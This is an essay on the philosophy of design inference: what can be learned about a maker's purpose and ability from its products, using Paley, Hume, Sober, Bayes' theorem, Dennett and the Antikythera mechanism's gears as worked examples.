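# Inferring the Aims and Abilities of a Far More Capable Creator from Its Products

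## Makers, products and selection: the background

Inferring a maker from its product means reasoning backwards from a thing to whatever produced it. Archaeologists reason this way about pottery, biologists about bones and flowers, and engineers about a competitor's machine. A *maker* is any process that produced the thing, including a potter or natural selection. The *product* is whatever the maker left that an observer can study, such as a tool, an organism, a computer program, or a state of the world. The best-known inference of this kind in philosophy is the argument from design, which infers from order in nature that a god arranged it. William Paley illustrated the argument in 1802 with a watch lying on a heath.

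Few people would object to inferring an intelligent maker from an object that nature could not produce unaided, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Arguments for God's Existence* extends this even to the traces of an alien civilisation. The inference is harder for eyes and wings, because they belong to nature, and nature presumably can produce what it contains. The same entry distinguishes inferring a designer from order and inferring what that designer is like. In David Hume's dialogue of 1779, Cleanthes argues that the world resembles a machine and that its author must resemble a human mind, "though possessed of much larger faculties". Some of Hume's replies grant a designer but dispute its attributes. Flaws in the work might point to an amateur or a committee, and even the most impressive order could establish only finite power and wisdom, however enormous.

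### Four questions about a maker

Arguments of this sort tend to conflate four questions. Was there an optimiser, meaning a maker whose products score much higher on some criterion than chance would give? How able was it? What is the product's function, meaning what it does that explains why it is there? And what was the maker's final aim, meaning what it wanted for its own sake?

We can learn that an object was optimised, and for what function, without learning its maker's ability or final aim. Anyone who takes a padlock apart can tell that something optimised it, since nearly every other arrangement of the same metal would fail to lock. Its function is also clear. The locksmith's ability is less clear, because a mediocre locksmith can copy a good design. The padlock may not reveal the locksmith's final aim either, since it could be identical whether the locksmith worked for wages or out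 of love for fine mechanisms.

A thing can have useful effects that are not its function, because they do not explain why it is there. Noses hold up glasses, but that is not why people have noses. In the 1970s, the philosopher Larry Wright proposed a way to distinguish functions from other useful effects. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996) explains, he held that the function of X is Z when X is there because it does Z, and Z is a result of X's being there. Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander later gave the idea a Darwinian form, in which a trait's function is the effect for which natural selection favoured it in the past.

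A function in Wright's sense is a fact about history, so a part's present use can mislead an observer about it. Feathers may first have spread because they helped in mating displays, then have improved insulation, and only later have made good flight surfaces. If so, someone who watched a bird fly and concluded that feathers arose for flying would be wrong, although flight may well explain why birds still have them. Robert Cummins proposed a rival account in 1975, on which a part's function is whatever it contributes to some capacity of the larger system, regardless of its past. Ron Amundson and George Lauder argued that palaeontologists have to use Cummins's sense because they generally can't find out how selection acted on extinct animals. For inferring things about a maker, though, Wright's sense is the useful one, because it connects what a part does with why it exists.

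### Selection for and selection of

Selection keeps some possibilities and discards others according to how they score on a criterion. The survivors have many properties, but usually only a few of those properties affected their survival. In 1984, the philosopher of biology Elliott Sober used his young son's toy to explain the difference between the properties that affect survival and those that don't.

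The toy is a closed cylinder containing a stack of discs with holes in them. The holes are large in the top disc and smaller in each disc below. *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws* (Sober 2010) describes a version with large red balls, medium yellow balls and small green balls, in which colour and size match without exception. If you turn the toy upside down, shake it, turn it back and shake it again, the balls sort themselves, with the red ones at the top, the yellow ones in the middle and the green ones at the bottom.

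Every ball at the bottom is small and green. The balls fell because they were narrower than the holes, and their colour made no difference. In Sober's terms, there was selection *for* smallness but only selection *of* greenness. Sober's companion chapter of 1984, *Force and Disposition in Evolutionary Theory*, summarises the distinction: "'Selection for' focuses on causes; 'selection of' picks out effects." In biology, there is selection for a trait in a population if and only if having the trait causes organisms to reproduce more successfully. Selection of a trait, as Sober (2008) defines it in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, requires only that individuals with the trait have a higher average fitness than individuals without it, for whatever reason.

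Imagine an observer who sees the sorted balls but not the discs. Sorting by size and sorting by colour would produce the same three layers, so the observer cannot tell which property determined the sorting. If the observer could drop in a large green ball and shake, the layer it ended up in would show which one did. The same problem arises in biology. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, and the two effects always occur together in animals. To find out which effect matters, Sober suggests asking how animals would fare if their hearts thumped without pumping, and how they would fare if their hearts pumped silently. Where two genes always occur together in a natural population, geneticists can disable each in turn, then both, and compare the results. All these methods need access to the sorting process, or to something that still works the same way.

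Jerry Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini, in their book *What Darwin Got Wrong*, raised a different difficulty about the toy. A cook who sifts flour wants what falls through the sieve, while a prospector who pans for gold wants what stays behind. So, they argued, whether the toy selects for being small or for being big depends on what its user wants. Sober agreed. He had stipulated that the "name of the game" was to reach the bottom and could equally have chosen the top, but either way the toy selects for size and not for colour. He added that natural selection needs no such stipulation, because there is selection for traits that enhance survival and reproduction and not for traits that reduce them. The exchange is relevant to makers generally because it separates how a mechanism works from what its user wants. An experiment can reveal which property of the balls the toy sorts by, but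 an observer could know every hole in every disc and still not know which heap the user wanted.

### Likelihood and Bayes' theorem

Observers who cannot experiment on the maker have to compare hypotheses about it, usually with probability theory. The central quantity is the *likelihood* of a hypothesis, which is the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true, written P(observation | hypothesis). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) calls the term an unfortunate choice, and it is easily confused with the probability of the hypothesis given the observation. The two probabilities can differ greatly. For example, about 57 per cent of the Americans who died in 2000 were aged 75 or over, but only about 8 per cent of Americans of that age died that year.

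Bayes' theorem connects them:

P(hypothesis | observation) = P(hypothesis) × P(observation | hypothesis) / P(observation)

P(hypothesis) is the *prior*, the hypothesis's probability before the observation, and the left-hand side is the *posterior*, its probability afterwards. If the hypotheses exclude one another and cover every possibility, P(observation) is the sum of prior times likelihood over all of them.

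Suppose an excavator finds a narrow-necked vessel and considers three hypotheses: someone made it to store water, someone made it to carry grain, or chance shaped it, as when a lump of clay happens to bake in a fire. Let the probability of such a vessel be 0.6 on the water hypothesis, 0.1 on the grain hypothesis and 0.001 on chance. (These need not add up to one, since each is conditional on a different hypothesis.) With equal priors, the calculation is as follows.

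| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone made it to store water | 1/3 | 0.6 | 0.2000 | 0.86 |
| Someone made it to carry grain | 1/3 | 0.1 | 0.0333 | 0.14 |
| Chance shaped it | 1/3 | 0.001 | 0.0003 | 0.001 |

The last column comes from dividing each product by their sum, 0.2337. Different priors would change it. If earlier finds at the site led the excavator to start with 0.1 for water, 0.8 for grain and 0.1 for chance, the posteriors would be about 0.43, 0.57 and 0.0007, making grain the most probable. The ratio of the likelihoods would stay the same, because the narrow neck favours water over grain six to one whatever the priors. That is why the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes likelihoods as the less subjective part of the calculation. People who disagree about priors can still agree on likelihoods if, for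 example, they know how often a given cause has a given effect.

For the vessel, that knowledge is about people. People spill liquids, and a narrow neck helps prevent spills. They want to reach into a grain jar by hand, and many of their jars have survived for comparison. All three numbers depend on facts of this kind, even the one for chance, because the excavator has to know what clay does when nobody works it. If the maker were a creature that took in water through its skin and knew nothing of grain, it is hard to say what would justify choosing 0.6 over 0.9 or 0.01. Sober's critique of design arguments, most recently in *The Design Argument* (2018), concerns this dependence on background knowledge.

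The example also separates the four questions. Comparing both human hypotheses with chance addresses whether there was an optimiser, and comparing water with grain addresses the function. The table covers neither the potter's ability nor the final aim. To include the final aim, the excavator would have to split the water hypothesis into, say, water for the potter's family and water for sale, and then find a feature of the vessel that is more probable under one than the other.

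### Natural selection as a maker without a mind

Natural selection is another candidate maker, besides people and chance. It operates wherever organisms vary, the variations affect how many offspring they leave, and the offspring inherit the variations. It is a maker in the plain sense that it produced eyes and wings. It is also an optimiser, because such organs serve survival and reproduction far better than a random assembly of the same tissue would.

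Sober's toy shows only part of this. Luque (2016), in *From Toys to Games*, objects that a sieve only removes things, whereas organisms also reproduce. His alternative starts with one blue ball and one red ball on a screen. In each generation, every blue ball adds two copies of itself and every red ball adds one. After five generations there are 243 blue balls and 32 red ones, so the blue share has risen from 50 to 88 per cent without any ball being removed. Over time, small changes can also build on one another. Luque cites the experiment that Richard Lenski and colleagues began in 1988 with twelve identical populations of the bacterium *Escherichia coli*. Over more than 50,000 generations, one population evolved the ability to feed on citrate, which the species normally cannot use, but only after a particular series of earlier mutations.

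Natural selection involves no plan. Veit (2021), in *Samir Okasha's Philosophy*, observes that popular writing often describes "mother nature" as choosing the best traits and discarding the worst. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Evolution As Alien God*, suspects that even people who say evolution has no mind still picture a helpful spirit. In an earlier essay, *An Alien God*, Yudkowsky (2007) illustrates how the process differs from engineering. Foxes are well suited to catching rabbits, which are themselves well suited to escaping foxes. No engineer would design one part of a toaster to send current to the coils and another part to block it. The conflict arises because fox genes spread among foxes and rabbit genes among rabbits, with nothing overseeing both.

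Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini argued that natural selection cannot select for a trait, because it has no mind. If a heart's pumping and thumping always go together, they said, a mindless process cannot favour one over the other. Sober replied that selection for a trait is a causal relation, and pumping can cause survival whether or not anyone tells it apart from thumping. On his view, a mindless maker can therefore give its products functions in the full sense. Natural selection has no final aims, however, since it does not want anything. Writers who speak of its aim can only mean the criterion that its products tend to score well on, which is roughly reproductive success.

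### What "far more capable" can mean

The *capability gap* is the difference between what a maker can do or understand and what the observer can. Cleanthes's "much larger faculties" could mean several things, and a maker could have one without the others.

One maker may have more computation than another. Suppose two people plan a delivery route using the same map, and one compares five routes while the other compares them all. Both have the same facts, but the second works through more of the consequences. More time is a separate advantage. A village that tries a new glaze every year for five centuries may end up with better glazes than a cleverer potter who has only one summer, even if nobody in the village could explain why the glazes work.

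A maker who knows more than the observer can exploit effects that the observer has never heard of. A porous clay jar keeps water cool because some of the water seeps through and evaporates. An observer who did not know this might attribute the porosity to poor workmanship, and so misjudge both the jar's function and the potter's skill.

The last sense concerns the *option set*, everything the maker could have made or done instead. A potter who also works in copper and glass has more options than one who has only river clay. This matters for inference because a feature is evidence of a purpose only to the extent that the maker could have left it out. If a potter's tools could produce only narrow necks, a narrow neck would be equally probable whether the jar was for water or grain, and the six-to-one ratio would fall to one to one.

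Natural selection shows that a maker can have a great deal of one of these kinds of capability and very little of another. It has had billions of years and an enormous number of organisms, but it works without knowledge, and each step is limited to variants that mutation supplies and that can survive. Yudkowsky gives the human retina as an example. The light-sensitive cells lie at the back, the nerve fibres run in front of them, and there is a blind spot where the fibres pass out through the retina. In some other animals, the fibres run behind the cells. A human engineer could turn the cells and reroute the nerves in a single redesign, but no single mutation does both, and an animal with only half of the change would be blind.

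## The view that structure reveals purpose

On the most optimistic of the four views, a product's structure is usually enough to show what the product is for. This is an old idea. Kojonen (2022), in *Can Evolved Biological Teleology Provide Evidence of Design?*, quotes Xenophon's Socrates, who asks a companion to compare things that give no sign of their use with things that clearly do some good, and to say which came from chance. Paley later tried to supply the reasoning behind the answer, but William Whewell, writing in 1834, thought that nobody reaches it by reasoning, because the arrangement of the parts impresses it directly on the mind.

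### Paley's watch

Paley wrote that if you found a stone on a heath, you might suppose it had always lain there, but that this answer would not do for a watch. If the watch's parts had different shapes or sizes, or were arranged in a different order, it would either not run or not tell the time. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Design Arguments for the Existence of God* finds two signs of design in this passage: the watch does something an intelligent being would value, and it could not do so if its parts were different.

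Few natural objects show both signs. A stone makes a useful doorstop, but so would almost any other stone. The arrangement of grains in a heap of gravel would be very hard to repeat, but no use depends on it. Together, the two signs also narrow down the maker's purpose. A watch can hold down a pile of paper, but it would do so just as well with its wheels in any other order. The order of the wheels and the number of teeth on each are fairly probable if the maker wanted to tell the time and extremely improbable if the maker wanted a paperweight.

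Paley's argument relies only on the two signs, so it avoids Hume's objection that the world is too unlike a house for anyone to infer a similar cause. Darwin posed a more serious problem for it, because natural selection can produce both signs without a mind. But Darwin changed the explanation of what made the eye, not of what the eye is for. His friend Asa Gray pointed out in 1876 that all the facts about the eye that had convinced people of design "remain just as they were". Gray was defending a divine designer, a much bigger claim than the view needs. Richard Dawkins, who rejects any such designer, made the smaller claim in *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986) that an engineer can usually work out what a designed object is for by looking at its structure.

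### Dennett's method

Dennett (1990), in *The Interpretation of Texts, People and Other Artifacts*, described how an engineer or an archaeologist would infer an object's purpose from its structure. The interpreter begins by assuming that every part is there for a good reason, then asks what aim would make those parts a good choice. The interpreter judges each candidate aim by how well the object would serve it. If an object would make a demonstrably inferior cherry-pitter, that counts against its being a cherry-pitter. When a part doesn't fit, the interpreter should first suspect that the account is missing some consideration, and only later that the maker blundered.

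Dennett's examples include the *cerce*, a device that medieval masons used somehow in building cathedral vaults. The architectural historian Viollet-le-Duc took it for a movable piece of staging. John Fitchen argued that it would have been too weak for that when extended, and that such staging would have left irregularities in the stonework that the vaults do not have. He concluded that it was only an adjustable template, and supported this by working out a better way for the masons to have held up the stones. Only part of Fitchen's case came from the structure of the *cerce* itself, since the evidence about irregularities came from the vaults, a second product of the same makers.

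The method is meant to recover the reason for a design, not to identify who or what had that reason. Dennett imagines sending Martian biologists a laying hen, a Pekingese, a barn swallow and a cheetah, and asking which ones breeders had shaped. The hen's neglect of her eggs might suggest breeding, as might the Pekingese's helplessness. But the swallow likes to nest on structures built by carpenters, so the Martians might mistake it for a pet. All the biologists Dennett consulted agreed that artificial selection leaves no sure marks. A Martian could therefore correctly infer that wings are for flying without knowing whether anyone intended them to be.

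### The Antikythera mechanism

In 1900, sponge divers found an ancient shipwreck near the Greek island of Antikythera. The wreck held a corroded lump that later broke open to reveal bronze gears. It now survives as 82 fragments containing 30 gears. Dennett asks whether it was a clock, the works of a moving statue or an orrery, a mechanical model of the heavens. He answers that it was almost certainly an orrery, and "the proof of that is that it would be a good orrery". Researchers have since learned enough about the gears to try his method on each one.

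The numbers of teeth on the gears are evidence of what the Antikythera mechanism was for. As Scientific American's *Decoding an Ancient Computer* explains, one turn of a 64-tooth gear stood for a year, and since that gear drives a 38-tooth gear, the smaller one turns 64/38 times a year. Each further pair of gears multiplies the rate by another fraction. Greek and Babylonian astronomers knew that the moon circles the sky 254 times in 19 years relative to the stars. One train in the mechanism contains a gear of 38 teeth, which is twice 19, and a gear of 127, which is half of 254. The other gears in the train contribute a factor of four, so the moon's pointer turns 4 × 127/38 = 254/19 times a year, which matches the astronomers' figure exactly.

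A large gear at the back of the Antikythera Mechanism has 223 teeth. In *Decoding the ancient Greek astronomical calculator known as the Antikythera Mechanism*, Freeth, Bitsakis and colleagues (2006) linked this gear to the Saros, a Babylonian cycle for predicting eclipses. An eclipse happens only when the moon is new or full and near the plane of the Earth's orbit. After 223 lunar months, the moon returns to about the same phase, position relative to that plane and distance from the Earth, so a very similar eclipse follows. Since 223 is a prime number, gears can reproduce the cycle exactly only if one of them has 223 teeth or a multiple of 223. A maker who only wanted a gear of about that size would have found 224 teeth easier to mark out.

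The dial that this gear drives supports the reading. From 48 surviving marks, Freeth and colleagues worked out that its four-turn spiral had 223 divisions. They also found 16 groups of characters marking eclipses, spaced one, five or six months apart. They compared this sequence with the eclipses that occurred between 400 and 1 BC and found 121 starting dates from which it matched exactly.

That left four gears mounted on the large one with no apparent purpose. Tony Freeth recalls in Scientific American's *An Ancient Greek Astronomical Calculation Machine Reveals New Secrets* that it took months to understand them. One has a pin that fits into a slot in its neighbour. Michael Wright, a former curator at London's Science Museum, had noticed that the two gears' axles are just over a millimetre apart, so the second gear speeds up and slows down as it turns, as the moon does in its path across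 the sky. Without this offset, the gears would turn at the same rate and the arrangement would seem useless. Wright had considered and rejected the idea that the gears reproduced the moon's motion, because the large gear turned much too fast in his model of the mechanism, but it turns slowly enough in Freeth's.

Two gears of 53 teeth were stranger still. Fifty-three is an awkward number to mark out, and the two gears cancel each other's effect on the eclipse dial, so an observer who knew only about eclipses would call them pointless. They make sense once the large gear has a second job, which is to carry the pin and slot round at the right speed. The moon moves slowest at the far point of its orbit, and that far point itself drifts round the sky in just under nine years. The maker could calculate the drift from two known cycles. The moon returns to its far point 239 times in 223 lunar months.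 It also circles the stars 254 times in 235 lunar months, which is 223 × 254/235 times in 223 months. The far point's own movement is the difference:

223 × 254/235 − 239 = 477/235 turns, and 477 = 9 × 53.

Since 53 is also prime, a gear train needs it as a factor to reproduce this rate exactly. Freeth and colleagues call the 53-tooth count "powerful confirmation" of their model, and it is hard to think of another reason to use such an awkward number. This is Dennett's method at its best, because assuming that the maker had a reason for an apparently senseless part led to a discovery, and simple arithmetic could have refuted that assumption.

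The researchers had inscriptions as well as gears to work from, however. In 1905 and 1906 the philologist Albert Rehm read the numbers 19, 76 and 223 in an inscription on one of the fragments, and X-rays in 2005 revealed what Freeth calls a user manual on the back cover. The gears were not easy to interpret without this help. Derek de Solla Price published a full reconstruction in 1974, using X-rays of the gears, and Freeth's first paper rejected most of it. The large gear had no use in any model before 2006. Still, 223 is significant because of a fact about the moon, which an astronomer who had never heard of the Greeks could recognise. That is a good reason to count the mechanism in favour of the view.

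### Reading character from faults

Dennett's interpreter treats an apparent fault as a sign of an incomplete explanation, whereas Yudkowsky's *An Alien God* treats it as evidence about the maker. The backward retina counts against a maker that plans ahead, and the conflict between foxes and rabbits counts against a single maker with a single purpose. Yudkowsky jokes that such conflicts are better evidence for many competing gods than for one.

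The essay's most useful examples are improvements that would have had little or no downside. Ichneumon wasps paralyse caterpillars, which their larvae then eat alive. A wasp that also numbed its prey would lose almost nothing. Old elephants starve when their last set of teeth wears out, and since they will have no more calves, a painless death would not reduce their reproduction. We would expect a maker that cared even slightly about suffering to prevent it when doing so required no sacrifice. This suffering was not prevented, so Yudkowsky infers a maker to which suffering is irrelevant. If preventing it had required a large sacrifice, the omission would be much weaker evidence, because a maker that cared about suffering might have cared about something else more.

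The wasp is evidence of indifference, however, only if its maker could have given it numbing venom. Nor does conflict always mean several makers, since the inventor of a board game gives both sides the means to win. Fox and rabbit could likewise be the work of one maker who wanted the chase. Yudkowsky also had the advantage of knowing the answer. He suggests that people "might have predicted" such a maker if they had really looked at nature, but he doubts that anyone before Darwin drew the conclusion. The features he lists fit natural selection much better than they fit a kindly engineer. This shows that faults can help decide between makers already under consideration, but it is weaker evidence that an observer could start from the faults and arrive at natural selection.

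### Intention and use

Philosophers of technology have objected that the purpose an object serves best may not be its real one. Vermaas, Carrara and colleagues (2010) argue in *The Design Stance and Its Artefacts* that Dennett conflates two ways of describing a designed thing. Interpreters can assign functions by their own judgment, as when investigators of a gas explosion find that a light switch acted as the detonator, though nobody designed it to be one. They can also try to recover the functions that a designer assigned. Engineers usually mean the designer's functions, which can differ from those an interpreter assigns.

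Their main example, taken from Krist Vaesen and Melissa van Amerongen, is a group of ancient vessels that contain copper and iron and would work as electric cells. If we ask what such an object would be good at, "battery" is an excellent answer. A rival hypothesis is that the vessels held sacred scrolls, and that their makers believed the two metals protected the scrolls against divine terror. In *La hermenéutica artefactual de Daniel Dennett*, a Spanish-language defence of Dennett, León and Lawler (2019) add that researchers have ruled out the electrical uses proposed so far. In some cases a necessary component was missing, and in others chemical analysis showed that the supposed reaction had never happened.

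Copper and iron would be an improbable choice for a scroll case if its makers thought about metals as we do, but a natural one if they held the belief about divine terror. Vermaas and colleagues therefore still ask what would make the parts a good choice, but they want the interpreter to answer from what the designer knew. This is a sensible repair, but it means that structure is no longer enough to infer purpose, because the shape of a jar doesn't show what its maker believed about copper.

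Other philosophers emphasise use. Beth Preston holds that an artefact's established function comes from what earlier things of its kind did for people that led makers to keep producing them, regardless of any one designer's intentions. A single specimen shows little of that history. People seem to consider both intention and use when they judge artefacts. León and Lawler describe an experiment by Deborah Kelemen in which people heard about an inventor who built a device to stretch shrunken clothes and a friend who now used it every day to stretch his back. Most said that the device was for stretching clothes. In other experiments, people sided with the newer use when many users had adopted it. They also refused to call a bundle of nylon strips on a pole a mop, even though its inventor intended it to be one, because nylon would not soak up water.

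Dennett had already answered much of this. In his view, an inventor is "just another user", who may know more than most about the device but does not have the final say over what it is for. Someone trying to build a new alarm clock may produce something useful only as a paperweight. Alan Turing and John von Neumann did not design their computing machine for word processing, but it does that extremely well. Old flat-irons now make better bookends than irons. Dennett even says that we judge function more reliably when we ignore the inventor's records, and that the question "What is it for?" need not have one right answer.

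León and Lawler also defend Dennett on the vessels. They argue that when he speaks of a designer's reasons, he means those of a hypothetical designer we imagine to make sense of the object, so it doesn't matter whether a real designer had them. They accept the uncomfortable consequence that the vessels may in some sense have been batteries all along, although the people who kept scrolls in them did not know it.

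Dennett protects the method by changing what it is supposed to find, from the maker's real purpose to the purpose that best fits the object. That may be acceptable as an account of what an object can do for us, but it is of little help to anyone who wants to know about the maker. Supplying electricity was not the jars' function in Wright's sense, because it does not explain why anyone put copper in them if nobody knew about electricity. The method reveals a maker's aim only when the best-fitting purpose is also the real one. The two often coincide, since people mostly make things that work, but the jars show that we cannot tell from the fit alone when they differ.

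### What the method takes for granted

A device's structure matches its maker's purpose only if the maker was competent. The Antikythera mechanism may be a weaker example of this than Dennett supposed. Szigety and Arenas (2025), in *The Impact of Triangular-Toothed Gears on the Functionality of the Antikythera Mechanism*, simulated its gears and found that the triangular shape of the teeth barely affected the pointers. But when they added the manufacturing errors that Mike Edmunds had measured, they found that the mechanism would probably have jammed before showing 120 days of the sun's movement. All the gears are linked, so one jammed pair stops everything. The news site Ancient Origins, in *30 Surviving Gears Show the Antikythera Mechanism Was an Ancient Analog Computer*, attributes the result to corrosion, which probably makes the errors look larger than they were. *Reconstructing the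 lost eclipse events of the Saros spiral* (2022) criticizes computer models of the mechanism more generally for assuming an ideal device without mechanical errors.

If it did jam, it would have been a bad orrery, and Dennett's proof would fail as he stated it. The case for an astronomical purpose would hardly change, though, because the numbers 223 and 53 would still need explaining. The inference requires a maker who chose the parts sensibly, which a clumsy workman can do. If the maker had also miscalculated the numbers, the evidence for that purpose would be much weaker.

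The observer also has to know the circumstances in which the maker worked. León and Lawler cite Dennett's example of Martians who find the 8088 chip, a complete computer processor, inside an old electronic typewriter. The chip can do far more than a typewriter needs, but it was used because installing a mass-produced computer cost less than designing a simpler chip. The Martians could not learn this by examining the circuits, and they might look for a purpose grand enough to justify the chip's abilities.

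Finally, an observer can identify the right purpose only if they consider it. Sathishkumar (2026), in *An Antikythera Field Trip*, recounts that an archaeologist suggested as early as 1902 that the mechanism might be an astronomical clock, but others dismissed the idea because such a device seemed too advanced for its date. The suggestion was nearly right, and they rejected it because they underestimated the maker. An observer can also fail to think of the purpose at all. We are tempted to see batteries in the ancient vessels because we know more about electricity than their makers did. Conversely, if someone who had never heard of electricity found a real battery, the choice of metals would look arbitrary to them, and their best guess might well be that it was a scroll case.

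## The view that nothing follows without prior knowledge of the maker

People who disagree about what the ancient vessels were for still agree that human beings made them. When they choose between a battery and a scroll case, they rely on already knowing that human beings work copper, store things and hold religious beliefs. On the second of the four views, the inference depends on such knowledge. Unless observers have some reason, apart from the product itself, for their beliefs about the maker's aims and abilities, they can't tell what the product is for, or even whether anyone designed it. Hume's dialogue contains the classic arguments for this view, and Elliott Sober later gave it its most exact form.

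### Houses and worlds

In Hume's *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion*, a sceptic called Philo raises the objections. He starts from the principle, which Cleanthes accepts, that we learn causes only from experience. Someone seeing the world for the first time could not name the cause of a single event. Order is therefore evidence of design only to the extent that we have seen order come from design. We have seen this with houses, since builders put them up and loose stones and mortar never form one unaided.

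The inference gets weaker as the new case becomes less like the familiar ones. If we have found that blood circulates in some people, we can be sure that it circulates in others. If we had found this only in frogs and fish, we could strongly presume that it happens in people, but not be sure. Those who inferred that sap circulates in plants turned out to be wrong. Philo thinks the universe is so unlike a house that inferring an architect for it is a guess. He also asks why thought, that "little agitation of the brain", should be our model for the origin of everything, when it is only one of many causes and we have observed it only on this planet.

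A weak analogy still provides a little evidence, but Philo's next objection, if it succeeds, leaves none. He argues that we infer one kind of thing from another because we have repeatedly seen the two together. There is only one universe, and nobody saw it begin, so we lack the "experience of the origin of worlds" that we would need to say what worlds come from. Cleanthes protests that the same objection would refute Copernicus, since nobody has seen other earths move. Philo answers that we have, because Venus and the moon are other earths. Galileo, he says, carefully showed that the moon resembles our earth before reasoning from one to the other. So Philo would accept experience of sufficiently similar cases, even if nobody had watched this particular maker at work.

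Swinburne (1968) argues in *The Argument from Design* that none of Philo's formal objections defeats a carefully stated argument from design. To the objection that the universe is a single case, he replies that whether a thing is unique depends on how we describe it. Cosmologists reach well-tested conclusions about the universe as a whole, and anthropologists study the origin of the only human race we know. This reply is good but limited. Cosmologists succeed because the universe consists of matter and radiation that they can study in smaller amounts. To reason in the same way about what a maker of universes would want, we would need to know something about what such makers want, and there are no smaller examples to study.

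Even if Cleanthes is right on both points and the world has something like a designer, many kinds of designer would fit, and Hume has Philo list them. We admire a fine ship and imagine a brilliant carpenter, then find a dull man who copied a design that others had improved over centuries of trial and error. Many worlds might likewise have been "botched and bungled" before this one. Crowds of people cooperate to build ships and cities, so several gods may have cooperated here. When one pan of a balance rises, we know the other holds an equal weight, but if that pan is hidden we can't tell whether the weight is one body or several. This world could be the first attempt of an infant deity who abandoned it in embarrassment, or the work of a senile god who has since died.

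These rival explanations undermine different conclusions. If the carpenter copied, the ship's quality is poor evidence of his ability. If a committee made the world, it may serve conflicting aims. If the maker was an infant who gave up, the world may not be what he was trying to make. The passage about the ship, published eighty years before Darwin's *Origin of Species*, also describes how many small improvements could produce something of a high standard even though nobody involved understood it very well.

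Cleanthes's best reply is to imagine a voice in the clouds, far louder than any human voice, that speaks sensibly to every nation at once in its own language. Nobody would attribute it to the wind, however strange its source. He adds a library of books that breed like plants and animals, and says that nobody who read one could doubt that it came from something like a mind. These are good counterexamples to the claim that we can infer nothing about an unfamiliar maker. But the listeners do have relevant knowledge, because they know their own languages and know that wind doesn't produce grammatical sentences. The case for any particular purpose is weaker than the case for a mind, since a being that meant to deceive them might well begin with excellent advice.

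### Coins, pyramids and stars

In 1888, the logician John Venn wrote that deciding between chance and design requires knowing how often each operates in cases of the kind (in effect, a prior) and how probable each would make the observation (a likelihood). He illustrated this with a school list on which the names Brown, Jones, Robinson and Smith appear in that order. Four names have 24 possible orders, so a list in order of merit would put them in alphabetical order by accident once in 24 times. If nine lists in ten are arranged by merit and the rest alphabetically, the product of prior and likelihood is 0.9 × 1/24 = 0.0375 for merit and 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 for the alphabet. The probability that the list was arranged alphabetically is then 0.1/0.1375, or about 0.73.

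We can fill in those numbers because we know about schools. Venn thought such cases uncommon. Ten tossed coins would all land heads only once in 1,024 times, but if we find ten coins lying heads up on a table, how likely it is that someone arranged them depends on who had been in the room, and on whether they were children, coin collectors or gamblers.

Venn considered the case of the Great Pyramid. The astronomer Charles Piazzi Smyth had argued that its proportions record the number π, because half the perimeter of the base divided by the height is very close to π. Venn supposed for the sake of argument that only one in 10,000 possible heights would match so well. He said this still gives no odds in favour of design, because we know too little about the builders to say how often such people would aim at π. They might have produced the ratio without knowing it, just as a shipworm bores a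 round hole without knowing geometry. If they drew a circle with the pyramid's height as its radius, laid a cord around it and pulled the cord into a square for the base, the perimeter would be exactly 2π times the height.

The pyramid gives reason for caution about the Antikythera mechanism, where the numbers 223 and 53 were the best evidence of purpose. A product can contain a number that is significant to an astronomer but that its maker never had in mind. The gears are more convincing partly because no simple workshop procedure seems to yield 53 teeth by accident. The other reason relies on independent knowledge of the maker, since other records show that ancient astronomers used the cycles in question.

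Venn's last example was the stars. In 1767, John Michell calculated that if chance had scattered the 1,500 stars he considered, the odds would be nearly 500,000 to 1 against any six of them lying as close together as the Pleiades do. Venn accepted that calculations like this could show that the stars are not evenly scattered. But he saw no way to compare chance with a creator, because nobody can say how probable this arrangement is if a creator placed the stars. He concluded that we can decide between chance and design only for finite intelligences, whose knowledge and conventions we can estimate.

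John Maynard Keynes argued in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921) that long odds against chance do not by themselves favour any alternative. The alternative must also have some prior probability, and we must know how strongly it would have led us to expect what we see. Hume had complained that we have no experience of the makers of worlds. In these terms, his complaint is that we lack two probabilities Bayes' theorem requires: that of there being such a maker, and that of what we see if there were one.

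### Sober's sum over goals and abilities

Sober sets the prior aside and asks only whether the observed features favour design over chance, which they do if P(features | design) is greater than P(features | chance). He thinks this version of the design argument escapes Hume's objections as Hume stated them, because it does not require an eye to resemble a watch overall or require a sample of universes. The difficulty is in saying how probable the features would be if they were designed.

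That depends on what the designer wanted and could do. A designer who wanted above all to make an eye with just these features, and was able to, would make them certain. One who had no interest in eyes, or lacked the skill, would give them a probability of zero. The hypothesis that there was a designer covers all of these, so its likelihood is an average over them:

P(features | design) = Σ P(features | design, goals *g*, abilities *a*) × P(*g*, *a* | design)

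The sum runs over every pair of goals and abilities that a designer could have. The first factor in each term is the probability of the features if the designer had that pair. The second is the pair's weight, the probability that a designer, if there was one, would have those goals and abilities.

Suppose that an eye's features have a probability of one in a million by chance, and 0.5 if a designer wanted animals to see and knew how to make lenses out of living tissue. Suppose also that every other pair of aim and ability contributes nothing to the likelihood of design. If this pair has weight *w*, that likelihood is 0.5 × *w*, which exceeds one in a million when *w* exceeds two in a million.

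| Weight of the pair | Likelihood of design | Favoured hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 0.0005 | Design, by 500 to 1 |
| Two in a million | 0.000001 | Neither |
| One in a billion | 0.0000000005 | Chance, by 2,000 to 1 |

An unknown designer might have cared only for crystals, or only for something we have no word for, so we can't assume that the probability of its wanting animals to see is at least two in a million. That bar probably looks very low because we are thinking of human designers. Treating all the possible goals as equally probable doesn't help, because the answer then depends on how we divide them up. If we divide designers into those who want seeing animals and those who don't, the probability that a designer wants them is a half, before we allow for ability. If we list a billion things that a designer might want to make, it is one in a billion. The first division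 favours design and the second favours chance, though our ignorance is the same in both cases.

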